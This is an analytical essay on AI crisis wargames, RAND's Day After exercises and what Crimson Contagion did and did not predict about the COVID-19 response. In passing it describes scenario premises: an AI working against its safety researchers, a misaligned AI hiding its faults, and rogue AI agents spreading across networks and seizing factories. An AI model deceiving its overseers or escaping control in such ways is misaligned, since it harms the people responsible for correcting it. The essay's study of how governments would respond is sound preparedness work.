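About 25 sessions informed *AI 2027*. The writers worked forward one period at a time, choosing what seemed the most plausible next step. After reaching an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. Games are useful here because other people choose the next step and may choose something the writers hadn't considered.

The scenario then became the basis for further games, providing their starting point and the pace of AI progress. The Montréal organisers recommend reading it before the session. If a later game ends in a race between the United States and China involving a deceptive AI, that does little to confirm the scenario, since the players may have read it beforehand.

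The reading also makes it hard to learn anything about detection. In *AI 2027*, only a few officials know in early 2027 what OpenBrain's best system can do. Months later, the company's safety researchers find evidence that a newer system is working against them, and the public learns of this from a leaked memo. A committee of ten executives and officials then has to decide whether to freeze the system, while the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is two months behind. If the committee deliberated for two weeks at that point in the story, AI would advance by another two years' worth of research. Players who know this plot will suspect the AI from the first turn, even if their characters are supposed to be ignorant, whereas real officials would have to become suspicious without knowing the plot.

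### What the organisers claim for it

The AI Futures Project says that most games end with superintelligence and that in some of them governments are "asleep at the wheel", leaving power to the leading company. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a third world war. The group gives no counts for these outcomes, and there appears to be no public dataset recording when each government first acted. Readers have also asked for the rules. One commenter on *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a post recruiting a developer, found "precious little mechanical information" on the scenario's website.

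Past players include journalists, congressional staff, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers can probably play an AI company well. Congressional staff know government, but they don't run a president's crisis meetings. Most players presumably came because they already took the subject seriously. The AI Futures Project thanks Adler, among others, for reviewing drafts of *AI 2027*.

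The facilitator's rulings are another weakness. The player who remembered six hours wished the simulation could respond accurately to creative strategies, and felt that it depended on whatever the facilitator had time to decide on the spot. The facilitator also has to rule on whether a safety measure works, and the organisers have firm views about that. In an interview recorded in July 2026, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo argued that making a superintelligence safe would probably take more than a year, since a misaligned AI could hide its faults until it was too late. If a facilitator shares this view and the game starts nine months before superintelligence, trying to repair the AI while research continues will almost always fail, and only a pause can succeed. The results of the two variants matched this pattern.

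These faults would be serious in a measurement of government response times, but the organisers don't claim to have made one. They say the exercise has helped them and many participants think through how AI might develop, and they compare their scenario work to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan. This defence is reasonable, because a congressional aide can learn from a game that a pause needs the agreement of a company or country that may not want one, even if the facilitator's timeline is wrong.

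The group has since used the exercise to help develop policy. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in 2026 and again informed by tabletop exercises, describes a 2029 deal in which the United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. It is a recommendation, written as a story because the group thinks most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of such a deal at 5 to 20 percent. As of July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, so the deal in the story comes only just in time.

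The recruitment post proposed an online version that millions of people could play, with language models in the other roles and no human facilitator. It could record when each player noticed the danger, what they ordered and how much scenario time remained. Running the same opening at several takeoff speeds would show how much the assumed pace contributes to players' late responses, though the players would still be members of the public in the role of president.

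## RAND's Day After exercises: where officials lost time

In Intelligence Rising, students, researchers and think-tank staff played most of the governments. RAND's Day After exercises have involved more officials, and some players have held the kind of job they play. The exercises imitate the meeting at which a cabinet decides how to respond to an AI crisis. RAND's researchers then publish what the players argued about, what they wanted to know and what they wished somebody had prepared. The published accounts describe what delayed the players but not how long the delays lasted.

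### A cabinet meeting in two hours

The method is older than today's AI. For RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers led senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry through a fictional information-warfare crisis during a regional conflict.

The AI version needs 10 to 16 people, two hours and no preparation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes sessions in which the players form the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. Players speak for the interests of their post but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics, technology and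 the country's weak points are otherwise much as they are today.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis, and the players can ask questions. The players then discuss their objectives, the options their fictional staffs have drafted and the likely consequences, and agree on advice for the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse. The players hear another briefing, advise the president again and review their first recommendations. Some groups finish with what RAND calls backcasting, in which they work backwards to identify what the government could have done earlier to prevent the crisis or soften its effects. A notetaker records the judgments the advice depended on and the capabilities and playbooks the players wanted.

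An hour of discussion in a Day After exercise represents an hour of real discussion, whereas half an hour of play in Intelligence Rising represented two years. An argument that takes 20 minutes in the exercise could therefore plausibly take 20 minutes in the White House. But the exercise leaves out the staff work between meetings and everything that follows an order, which together would probably take up most of the time in a real response.

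Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with most of them in advance. Each exercise therefore skips detection and starts after prevention has failed.

According to RAND's Rich Girven, by mid-October 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, which took up more than 1,400 hours of players' time. That works out at 13 or 14 players per two-hour session. An undated page, RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. RAND's reports on the scenarios Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and Viral Uplift cover 20 sessions in total.

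### Robot Insurgency and its players

Robot Insurgency opens with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attackers targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems, and reports of similar attacks are arriving from around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the committee meets again and learns that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their motives.

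RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 players in all:

| Players | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 | Exercise 3 | Exercise 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
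| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

About a third of the players had US government experience. The former officials included deputy secretaries and other senior political appointees from several administrations. The serving officials were mostly civil servants, with some political appointees and military officers. All 11 players in the fourth exercise had government experience, while the third had one such player and nine junior analysts. Smith and colleagues often report how many of the four groups raised a point but not which ones, so readers can't tell whether the officials worried about different things from the analysts.

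RAND looked for people whose agencies deal with AI or national security, and for policymakers who had already shown an interest in AI. A real committee would probably know less about AI. The treasury secretary, for instance, might need a longer briefing before the discussion could start.

### Finding out who did it

In all four groups, the players' advice depended on who they thought had launched the attack. If they thought it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to move forces quickly to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If they thought it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If they thought it was an AI acting alone, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so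 a wrong guess would be worse than a slow response, because it could start a war with a country whose cooperation the government needed.

Players asked for a way to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and uncertainty about this pushed them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. This suggests that slow attribution can lead a government to act quickly on the wrong theory, as well as to hesitate.

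The exercise can't show how long attribution would take. In the scenario, it takes a week because the researchers put a week between the two meetings and announced the culprit at the second. A real investigation could take much longer, or end with the agencies still disagreeing.

The players did identify measures that could start during the investigation because they would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, cutting off data centres that might be infected, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Suppose attribution takes seven days and strengthening defences takes five. A government that starts both on the first day will have its defences ready on day five, rather than on day 12 if it waits for attribution. A government could draw up a list of such measures before any crisis,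 without first building a new attribution capability.

Players in an exercise outside RAND also had trouble with verification. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a session that the American think tank held alongside a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington on 8 April 2025. Players represented bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. They received ambiguous intelligence that an AI company might have lost control of a system, followed by signs of foreign interference and reports that China might have developed AGI. The teams struggled to decide which intelligence to believe and what response would be proportionate. Unlike the Robot Insurgency players, who knew there had been an attack, they first had to work out whether anything had happened. The institute concluded that current ways of responding to crises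 may not suit fast and ambiguous AI threats, but its account doesn't include timings or the number of participants.

### Deciding whether it is a crisis

In Robot Insurgency, 26 people had died, so no participant had to ask whether the situation was serious. RAND Europe worked with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, to develop a more gradual crisis for its sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model that the government had publicly backed and helped to fund.

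The officials had no agreed threshold for when a growing number of attacks became a national crisis rather than a routine matter for the cyber agencies. As a result, RAND reports, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. This is the clearest case in the Day After exercises of officials losing time during the session.

Officials also had a political reason to put off calling it a crisis. Acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting that the government had failed to supervise a company it had supported, and accepting the economic cost. The government also had no reliable way to assess the model independently, so it depended on what the developer chose to share, including risk assessments that might be biased in the company's favour.

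An escalation threshold would help most if it didn't depend on the developer's information. For example, a government could decide that its crisis committee will meet whenever cyberattacks force three hospitals to close their emergency departments within a week. Officials can count the closures without the developer's help, and they would have agreed on the number before knowing whose product was responsible. A threshold based on how dangerous the model is would bring back the argument over whose assessment to trust.

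It is less clear how much time a threshold would save. It might only spare ministers an hour of debate. It would save more if it led them to meet several days earlier, but the exercise can't measure that because it starts with the cabinet already assembled.

Players in the Two Moonshots exercise disagreed about how much time they had. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of the exercise. At the start, American intelligence agencies report that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

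The players' advice depended on how long they thought the government had to act, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Some players thought that whoever reached AGI first would gain a decisive advantage, and they recommended more aggressive measures that would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. The players also had to judge technical claims, including those of a company that was asking for help and so had a reason to exaggerate. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims and to assess quickly whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

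Bypassing procedure could save a lot of time, but it isn't obvious that the result would be safer. The players who worried most about falling behind wanted to hinder China's AI programme or speed up America's, for example by funding investment, relaxing energy regulations or giving AI companies access to sensitive government data. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. If the first group got its way quickly, the government would respond to the Chinese programme sooner, but AI progress might also accelerate and leave less time to deal with an AI that nobody can control. Normal procedure causes delay, but in this scenario it also gives the second group a chance to object.

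### Getting an earlier warning

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players disagreed about when the government should escalate, whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, and whether AI changes the biological threat fundamentally or only makes existing dangers worse. They most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning.

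Unlike the other remedies, early warning lengthens the warning window, so a government can succeed without any ministry working faster. In the invented example of a 40-day response and a 30-day window, a surveillance system that detected a usable sign ten days sooner would let the same response finish just in time. A government that struggles to change its procedures might find it easier to buy laboratory tests, though it would still have to act on the results.

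People at a workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 also asked for more warning. The Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, organised the workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a full day of discussion among about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. Groups discussed possible versions of the year 2030, from a halt in AI progress to a superintelligence beyond human control, rather than advising on an unfolding emergency as they would in a crisis exercise.

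In the closing session, participants asked for as much warning as possible, and one wanted measurable milestones with a response attached to each, in effect a set of escalation thresholds. The group discussing an American superintelligence feared that rivals would be tempted to strike before the gap grew too wide. The group discussing a Chinese one worried that, if China kept it secret, other countries would find out too late.

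Participants who discussed the uncontrollable superintelligence thought events would move much faster than decision-makers could. But the scenario left little room for any other conclusion, because in Cass-Beggs and da Mota's description, adapted from a background paper participants received beforehand, humanity can probably no longer stop such an AI once it exists. The workshop is a useful record of what informed Canadians wanted their government to prepare, but it contains no evidence about how fast participants would have acted, because nobody had to decide anything.

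### Orders that nobody knew how to carry out

Players in all four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to shut down infected machines but questioned whether the government could do it. They preferred a targeted shutdown because a general shutdown of networked vehicles, robots and control systems would itself do great harm. To target the shutdown, the government would need to know which systems exist, where they are and who operates them. It would also need cooperation from the companies that build and run them, some of which are abroad. Some players pointed out that an infected machine might not respond to a remote command, so manufacturers would have to build the off switch into the hardware. Two groups also discussed how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

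The players didn't know which infrastructure to protect first either. They had nothing better to start from than the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which covers whole industries and doesn't identify the most vulnerable sites. The European officials had the same difficulty because their agencies had never assessed how exposed critical infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks. Such an inventory takes a lot of routine work, which agencies can do in a quiet year but probably not in the week after an attack.

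In the second turn, the Robot Insurgency players wanted to attack the AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. One group noticed that its plans required talking to companies, allies and the public over telephone and computer networks that the AI had probably taken over. Two groups argued over whether to tell the public to destroy dangerous machines, but neither reached a decision. Some players feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

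All four groups wanted China's cooperation by this point, but they doubted that anyone could arrange international cooperation from scratch in the time available. They thought the two governments should set up a back channel on rogue AI before any crisis. The European sessions ended with a similar finding, that negotiations between countries were too slow to help during the crisis. The officials all played members of one cabinet, so this may reflect what they expected of such talks rather than negotiations held in the room.

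In the first turn of the European scenario, the cabinet had an obvious remedy, which was to put pressure on FlowGPT's developer. In the second turn, a competitor released an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. It was as capable as FlowGPT and had few safety restrictions. Ordering the company to cut off criminal customers wouldn't stop them from using this model, because a government can't recall copies that are already on their computers. Cabinets that had spent the first turn working out how to handle the developer now had to protect the potential victims instead.

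In both the American and European sessions, players depended on private companies for knowledge. The Robot Insurgency players noted that most people who can analyse a dangerous AI system work in the private sector, and that only the owners of the affected networks could see much of what the AI was doing. Some suggested a standing arrangement for borrowing experts from AI companies at short notice. The European officials wanted developers to pass information to governments regularly, and saw public funding and government contracts as a way to make them do it.

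In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) draw on published research, interviews and five tabletop exercises designed by RAND to conclude that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time. They suggest, among other things, that leading AI companies set up formal escalation routes and that smaller firms name an executive responsible for AI and write procedures for humans to override it. An escalation route could save time before a government hears of a problem, because an engineer who notices something strange would know whom to tell and that person would have to respond. The exercises were only one of three sources for these recommendations, so it's hard to say how much support they add.

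Nearly everyone wanted a plan. The Robot Insurgency players wanted one for identifying, tracking and shutting down infected systems, and thought the United States had neither thought this through nor prepared for it. Peter Huang, who attended the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise, said that no plan or manual existed for any of the contingencies in the scenario, but he also thought it seemed impossible to write one that would cover every threat. That is a fair objection to writing a separate plan for each imagined crisis, but it matters less for tasks that come up in many crises, such as reaching a data centre's operator at night or establishing who can order the centre to disconnect.

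### The delays by stage

The table below sorts the main delays by stage of response time. The last column separates problems that delayed the players' own decisions from problems they expected to slow down a real government, as far as the published accounts allow.

| Stage | Delay | Exercise | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Biological surveillance too weak to give early warning | Viral Uplift | Expected |
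| Attribution | Attacker unknown, with incompatible responses for each suspect | Robot Insurgency | Held up decisions |
| Attribution | Ambiguous intelligence that was hard to verify | Institute for Security and Technology | Held up decisions |
| Judging that it is a crisis | No agreed escalation threshold | European sessions | Held up decisions |
| Judging that it is a crisis | No independent assessment of the AI model | European sessions | Held up decisions |
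| Judging that it is a crisis | Disagreement about AGI and the time left to act | Two Moonshots | Held up decisions |
| Finding the authority | Fast options that required bypassing normal procedure | Two Moonshots | Expected |
| Finding the authority | No rules of engagement for a rogue AI | Robot Insurgency | Expected |
| Finding the resources | AI experts mostly in private companies | Robot Insurgency | Expected |
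| Finding the resources | No assessment of the most exposed infrastructure | Robot Insurgency, European sessions | Held up decisions |
| Carrying out the measure | No known way to shut down selected systems | Robot Insurgency | Expected |
| Carrying out the measure | No ready channel to China or quick way to negotiate | Robot Insurgency, European sessions | Expected |

Most of the problems that delayed players' decisions came in the middle of the response, at attribution and at judging whether there was a crisis. This is because the exercise takes the form of a committee meeting, which covers only the stages that players can work through by discussion. Detection is over before the session starts, and the session ends before anyone carries out the players' advice. The table therefore can't show that attribution and judgment are the slowest stages in a real response.

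Robot Insurgency contains a hint that faster attribution might not speed up the overall response. At the start of the second turn, the players learned for certain who had attacked, which was the information they had most wanted. They still didn't know how to fight the AI, which systems they could shut down or how to reach China quickly. The crisis had also become much worse by then, so comparing the two turns doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the attacker. But if attribution took a day instead of a week, the government might reach the shutdown problem six days earlier and get stuck there.

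### What the sessions are evidence of

The notetakers focused on what players discussed rather than how long they spent on it. Girven mentions that RAND records moments of hesitation in each session, so it may have notes from which someone could reconstruct timings. Without those notes, nobody can tell whether the debate over thresholds took five minutes or half the session.

Smith and colleagues ran only four sessions, and made minor changes to the scenario and the options between them to sharpen the discussion. The groups had very different members, so when all four raised the same concern, as they did with attribution and shutdowns, it probably didn't depend on a few talkative people. A problem that only one group raised, such as the unreliable telephone network, could still be the most important, because the number of groups that mention a problem is a poor measure of how serious it is.

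The researchers built some of the findings into the scenarios. The Robot Insurgency players couldn't identify the attacker because the briefing left out who it was, and the European cabinets depended on the developer because the scenario gave them no independent way to test its model. Both problems are plausible, but the exercises can't confirm that they would occur, because the researchers imposed them. The players' doubts about shutting down selected machines are better evidence. RAND asked them to assume that the country's vulnerabilities were comparable to today's, so former senior officials who thought the government couldn't shut down only selected machines were drawing on their knowledge of the real government. Anyone can check their view with the agencies concerned.

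The method is also bound to find gaps, because notetakers look for capabilities and playbooks that the players want, even ones the discussion only implies, and the players don't have to pay for any of them. If a group thought existing plans were good enough, the notetaker would have little to write down. The resulting lists are long and mostly unranked, although the Viral Uplift players put early warning first. A minister who could fund only two items on the Robot Insurgency list would get no help choosing among secure communications, backup systems for hospitals and a team of AI analysts.

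Different exercises found similar gaps, which adds some weight to the findings. American officials disagreed about escalation thresholds in a biological crisis, European officials lacked them in a cyber crisis, and a participant in the Canadian workshop asked for something similar. But the exercises aren't fully independent, because RAND designed the first two with the same method and the people who attend such events tend to read the same publications. The exercises give governments a sensible list of things to check, but they don't show which gaps would delay a real government the most.

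### Replaying a scenario with the gaps filled

To learn which capabilities would help, Smith and colleagues proposed running Robot Insurgency again and giving players some of what earlier groups had asked for, such as better-protected infrastructure or the ability to analyse and attribute the attack quickly. They might also give players ready-made playbooks and ask for criticism.

RAND does not appear to have published such a replay. The Viral Uplift report of April 2026 and the European report of July 2026 both end with further capabilities and plans that players wanted. RAND's page on the games mentions hundreds of simulations but no comparison between groups with and without extra help. Girven also promised reports on other scenarios, including Cyber Surprise, and eventually a synthesis of them all. A synthesis might show which requests are most common, but it couldn't show whether granting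 them would save time.

Some of the material for a replay already exists. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) offers questions for officials to work through when AI-enabled cyberattacks threaten, covering options from working with companies to military action. Organisers could give these questions to some groups and not to others.

The groups would need new players, since anyone who has played Robot Insurgency already knows who the attacker is. Players' criticism would probably improve a playbook, but to learn whether it saves time, organisers would have to let players use it in a crisis and record when they first agree on a measure. Organisers would also have to check the quality of the advice, because a group following a bad plan can quickly reach a bad decision.

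Telling players in the first turn who the attacker is would shorten the argument about attribution, but it would be more useful for showing what they do with the time they save. If they quickly agree on a response that agencies could carry out, faster attribution is worth funding. If they spend the rest of the session asking how to switch off selected machines, the government should first find out which machines it can switch off and who would have to do it.

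## Crimson Contagion and the first months of COVID-19

Pandemic planners have been able to compare an exercise's findings with a government's response to a real event, which nobody has yet been able to do for an AI takeoff. In August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a functional exercise about an influenza pandemic that begins in China. Five months later the United States confirmed its first case of COVID-19, and the government soon ran into several of the problems the exercise had exposed.

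### Who took part and when play began

HHS had concluded from the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks that the government needed to practice for emergencies not led by FEMA, the usual lead agency for disasters. To prepare for the main exercise, HHS staff held an internal tabletop exercise in January 2019, officials from Chicago and Illinois joined another in April, and federal agencies discussed their roles at a seminar in May.

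The functional exercise ran from 13 to 16 August. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists 12 states as participants, along with 19 federal bodies, 87 hospitals, 74 local health departments or regional coalitions, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, and more than 100 private partners in health care. The White House National Security Council also took part, and over 35 operations centres opened for the exercise.

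In the scenario, tourists in China catch a new strain of H7N9, a bird flu virus that now spreads between people, and carry it home by air. Doctors detect the first U.S. cases in Chicago. Forecasters expect 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths in the country. The government's stockpiled vaccine doesn't match the virus but can serve as a first, priming dose, and one class of antiviral drugs still works.

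Play began 47 days after the first US case in the scenario. By then the health secretary had declared a public health emergency, the World Health Organization (WHO) had declared a pandemic, and the government had decided which groups would get the stockpiled vaccine. Players never had to notice the outbreak, convince a president that it was serious or choose when to ask the public to stay apart. Like RAND's Day After exercises, the exercise skipped the early decision to act, so it offers no evidence about how well officials would have used the first seven weeks.

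### What went wrong in the exercise

Federal plans from 2017 and 2018 made HHS the lead agency in a pandemic, but HHS had no way to assign tasks to other departments. In an ordinary disaster, FEMA does this through mission assignments, work orders it can pay for from its Disaster Relief Fund. HHS could ask other agencies for help and offer to reimburse them, but it had no money ready for that.

Players also disagreed about whether HHS led the whole response or only the medical side, with FEMA leading everything else. Senior officials had agreed beforehand that the White House would receive a single briefing, prepared by HHS. On the second day FEMA sent its own, with some different information, and the recipients didn't know which to rely on.

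HHS was severely short of money. At a virtual meeting on 15 August, officials put the cost of manufacturing vaccines alone at $6.2 billion. HHS concluded that it would need more than $10 billion as soon as anyone identified a new pandemic strain. It would have to ask Congress for the money, and it warned that such requests often take more than two months to fund. Meanwhile, other countries would be buying the same masks and drugs.

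The players weren't sure how to apply two laws that might have helped. The Stafford Act governs federal disaster aid and gives access to the Disaster Relief Fund. Its definition of a major disaster doesn't mention pandemics, and the only previous declarations for controlling a disease were in 2000, when West Nile virus reached New York and New Jersey. HHS thought a nationwide declaration unlikely. This doubt could slow other decisions. Chicago's health department estimated that closing the city's schools would cost about $40 million a week, and states were less willing to follow federal advice on closures until they knew Stafford Act money was coming. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government make companies put its orders first, but the players never settled whether they could use it for vaccines and medical supplies.

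HHS also found that the United States made too few masks, syringes and other supplies for a severe pandemic and could not count on importing them. States had trouble requesting the supplies that were available. There was no standard form, so they wrote their requests as essays, and they didn't know whether to send them to HHS's preparedness office or to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which is also part of HHS. When nobody acknowledged a request, they sent it again, and the duplicates caused further delays. One state asked for its full allocation of ventilators and vaccine doses and was surprised when HHS refused after assessing the state's needs itself.

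HHS published few figures for how long such requests took. On the first day, its regional office for New England asked for help deciding how hospitals should ration care, and it had no answer when the exercise ended on the fourth day. Officials verbally agreed to let states redirect certain federal grants for 30 days but never sent the written approval states needed to spend the money. Both matters were still unresolved when the exercise ended, so they show only a minimum delay. The exercise itself also caused some of the confusion. HHS acknowledges, for instance, that the problems with conference calls would probably have been resolved by day 47 of a real response.

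### The first 66 days of COVID-19

In *COVID-19* (2020), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described many of the early decisions. The majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee added more in 2022, after a nearly two-year investigation. The staff worked for a Democratic chairman and were judging a Republican administration, so their judgments need more caution than the dates they report.

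The table counts days from the first confirmed US case. The last column shows whether HHS, in its findings from the exercise, had identified the cause of the delay.

| Date in 2020 | Day | Event | Had HHS named the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January | 0 | First confirmed US case | – |
| 31 January | 10 | HHS declares a public health emergency | No, the scenario assumed the declaration |
| 24 February | 34 | The administration asks Congress for money | Partly |
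| 6 March | 45 | The president signs the first funding law | Yes |
| 8 March | 47 | Equivalent of the start of play in Crimson Contagion | – |
| 13 March | 52 | The president declares a national emergency, including under the Stafford Act | Yes, as legal doubt |
| 16 March | 55 | First nationwide attempt to slow the spread | No |
| 19 March | 58 | FEMA takes over as lead agency | Yes, as doubt about who leads |
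| 21 March | 60 | First large federal contracts for protective equipment | Yes |
| 27 March | 66 | The president uses the Defense Production Act to make General Motors prioritise ventilators | Yes, as legal doubt |

On day 47, the real government was somewhat behind the fictional one. It had declared a health emergency, but the WHO didn't call COVID-19 a pandemic until day 50, and the White House didn't ask the whole country to avoid gatherings until day 55.

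These counts also favor the government. The CDC learned of the new virus from a public report on 30 December 2019, 22 days before the first US case. If that report was the first usable sign, the government took at least 77 days to introduce nationwide measures and 82 days to sign the first large equipment contracts.

### The wait for money

HHS was right that it had little emergency money. According to the Senate committee, its two emergency funds held almost nothing in January 2020, and one had received no new money since 1999. HHS had also expected Congress to be slow to provide more, but President Donald Trump signed the first funding law 11 days after the administration asked for it. The money would have taken longer to reach the people who needed it.

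Alex Azar, then health secretary, told the committee that he had warned the White House budget office in early February that the government would need a large sum. The administration did not ask Congress for money until 24 February, perhaps three weeks later. In the request, the budget office wrote that "no agency has been inhibited in response efforts due to resources or authorities", but numerous federal officials told the committee that a lack of funds had held them back significantly.

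HHS had recommended that Congress and the budget office consider a standing $10 billion fund for vaccines and medical supplies. Such a fund would have made both waits unnecessary. If HHS could have drawn on the fund when it declared the health emergency, it would have had money 35 days before the funding law.

It isn't clear that HHS would have spent the money on masks in time. The government signed its first large contracts for protective equipment 15 days after the funding law. By then, an American manufacturer had spent three months warning of shortages and offering to expand production, but the government hadn't accepted.

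The factories were slow as well. The March contracts covered 598 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out small particles. Deliveries began in May, at least 41 days after the first contract was signed, and less than 2 percent of the respirators arrived that month. With the same lag, contracts signed on 31 January could have produced the first deliveries in mid-March, before the worst shortages. The quantities would probably still have been small, because HHS was also right that the country had too few factories.

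### A new lead agency in two hours

President Trump's emergency declaration on 13 March answered a question the exercise had left open. HHS had thought a nationwide Stafford Act declaration unlikely, but Trump made one, and by June he had also approved major disaster declarations for all 50 states. The official accounts show no sign that lawyers held up the first declaration, so the legal doubt may have caused little delay. A legal opinion written in advance would at least have removed that doubt as a reason to wait.

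The declaration released disaster money, and on 18 March Trump told FEMA to take over the response the next day. The official who ran FEMA's national coordination centre described "reorganizing the government in two hours". FEMA had never led the response to an infectious disease. Five days before Trump's order, the administration had issued a COVID-19 plan. According to the committee, the plan confirmed HHS as the lead, although GAO notes that it included an option for FEMA.

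The change dealt with the main problem HHS had found in August, because FEMA could give other departments tasks and pay them. For example, it assigned the Defense Department to provide 10 million N95 respirators. But the change came on day 58, and federal and state officials had not practised the new arrangement. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) reports that, according to HHS officials, Crimson Contagion had assumed FEMA would not lead because the Stafford Act doesn't list an influenza pandemic as a major disaster. The exercise had shown that the planned arrangement worked badly. If the White House had then chosen FEMA in advance, it could have avoided the hurried handover.

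Players had also failed to work out whether the Defense Production Act covered medical supplies. Seven months later, Trump used it to demand ventilators. In April, the Defense Department signed a $76 million agreement under the act for 3M to produce 78 million more N95 respirators by October. If officials had known the law better in March, they might have avoided days or weeks of argument, but the extra respirators would still have taken months to make.

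### Masks, and who got them

In its after-action report, finished in January 2020, HHS wrote that the country lacked the capacity to make enough of almost any pandemic supply and that the rest of the world couldn't fill the gap. In mid-February, HHS assessed internally that there were "no known immediate problems with medical supply chains". By then, China had taken control of its own medical production, and other countries had restricted exports. According to a federal report of 8 February, 96 percent of pharmacy owners and managers were short of surgical masks. The State Department nevertheless shipped 17.8 tons of donated protective equipment to China in early February.

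The two HHS statements are the best evidence in this episode that writing down a gap doesn't make a department watch for it. They don't strictly contradict each other, because one was about a future severe pandemic and the other about supplies at the time. By late March, some health workers were wearing rubbish bags in place of gowns.

The exercise had only partly foreseen the problems with states' requests for supplies. In March, several states waited at least a week for the national stockpile to ship what they had requested. The stockpile then divided its protective equipment by population. New York received about 20 percent of the surgical masks it requested and New Jersey less than 5 percent of the N95 respirators, while cases were surging in both states. Wyoming received more than 11 times as many respirators as it requested, and North Dakota received over 73,000 without making a request.

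A standard form, one of the remedies HHS proposed, might have shortened the week's wait. It couldn't have helped New Jersey much, because the amount a state received didn't depend on what it wrote on the form. On 19 April, officials decided to allocate supplies by need, and on the same day they sent out the last of the equipment held for states.

### What the exercise missed

The delay in testing was probably the worst one that HHS had not named. The CDC's first test kits were faulty, and it took weeks to find out why. Its own laboratory in Atlanta took several days to process samples. By 29 February the CDC had tested fewer than 1,200 people, when tens of thousands of Americans were probably infected. Players in Crimson Contagion had received maps of confirmed cases, so they didn't learn what happens when a government can't count cases.

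Participants in Crimson Contagion didn't practise bringing citizens home from abroad either. GAO found that when the first evacuation flight from Wuhan reached its quarantine site, HHS agencies were unsure which of them was in charge. Participants had been similarly confused about roles in the August 2019 exercise, though not over this task.

HHS also recorded strengths, some of which carried over into 2020. Twenty-four of the 29 departments and agencies invited at short notice to the virtual meeting on 15 August took part, and there was no serious technical trouble. HHS and FEMA leaders met every day, diagrammed how their chains of command fitted together, and formed a joint leadership group on paper. In 2020, the heads of FEMA and of HHS's preparedness office led a real one with a CDC representative. Officials from FEMA's parent department told GAO that placing HHS and FEMA staff in the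 same coordination centre had improved cooperation. The exercise may well have made this easier, but nobody measured how much time it saved.

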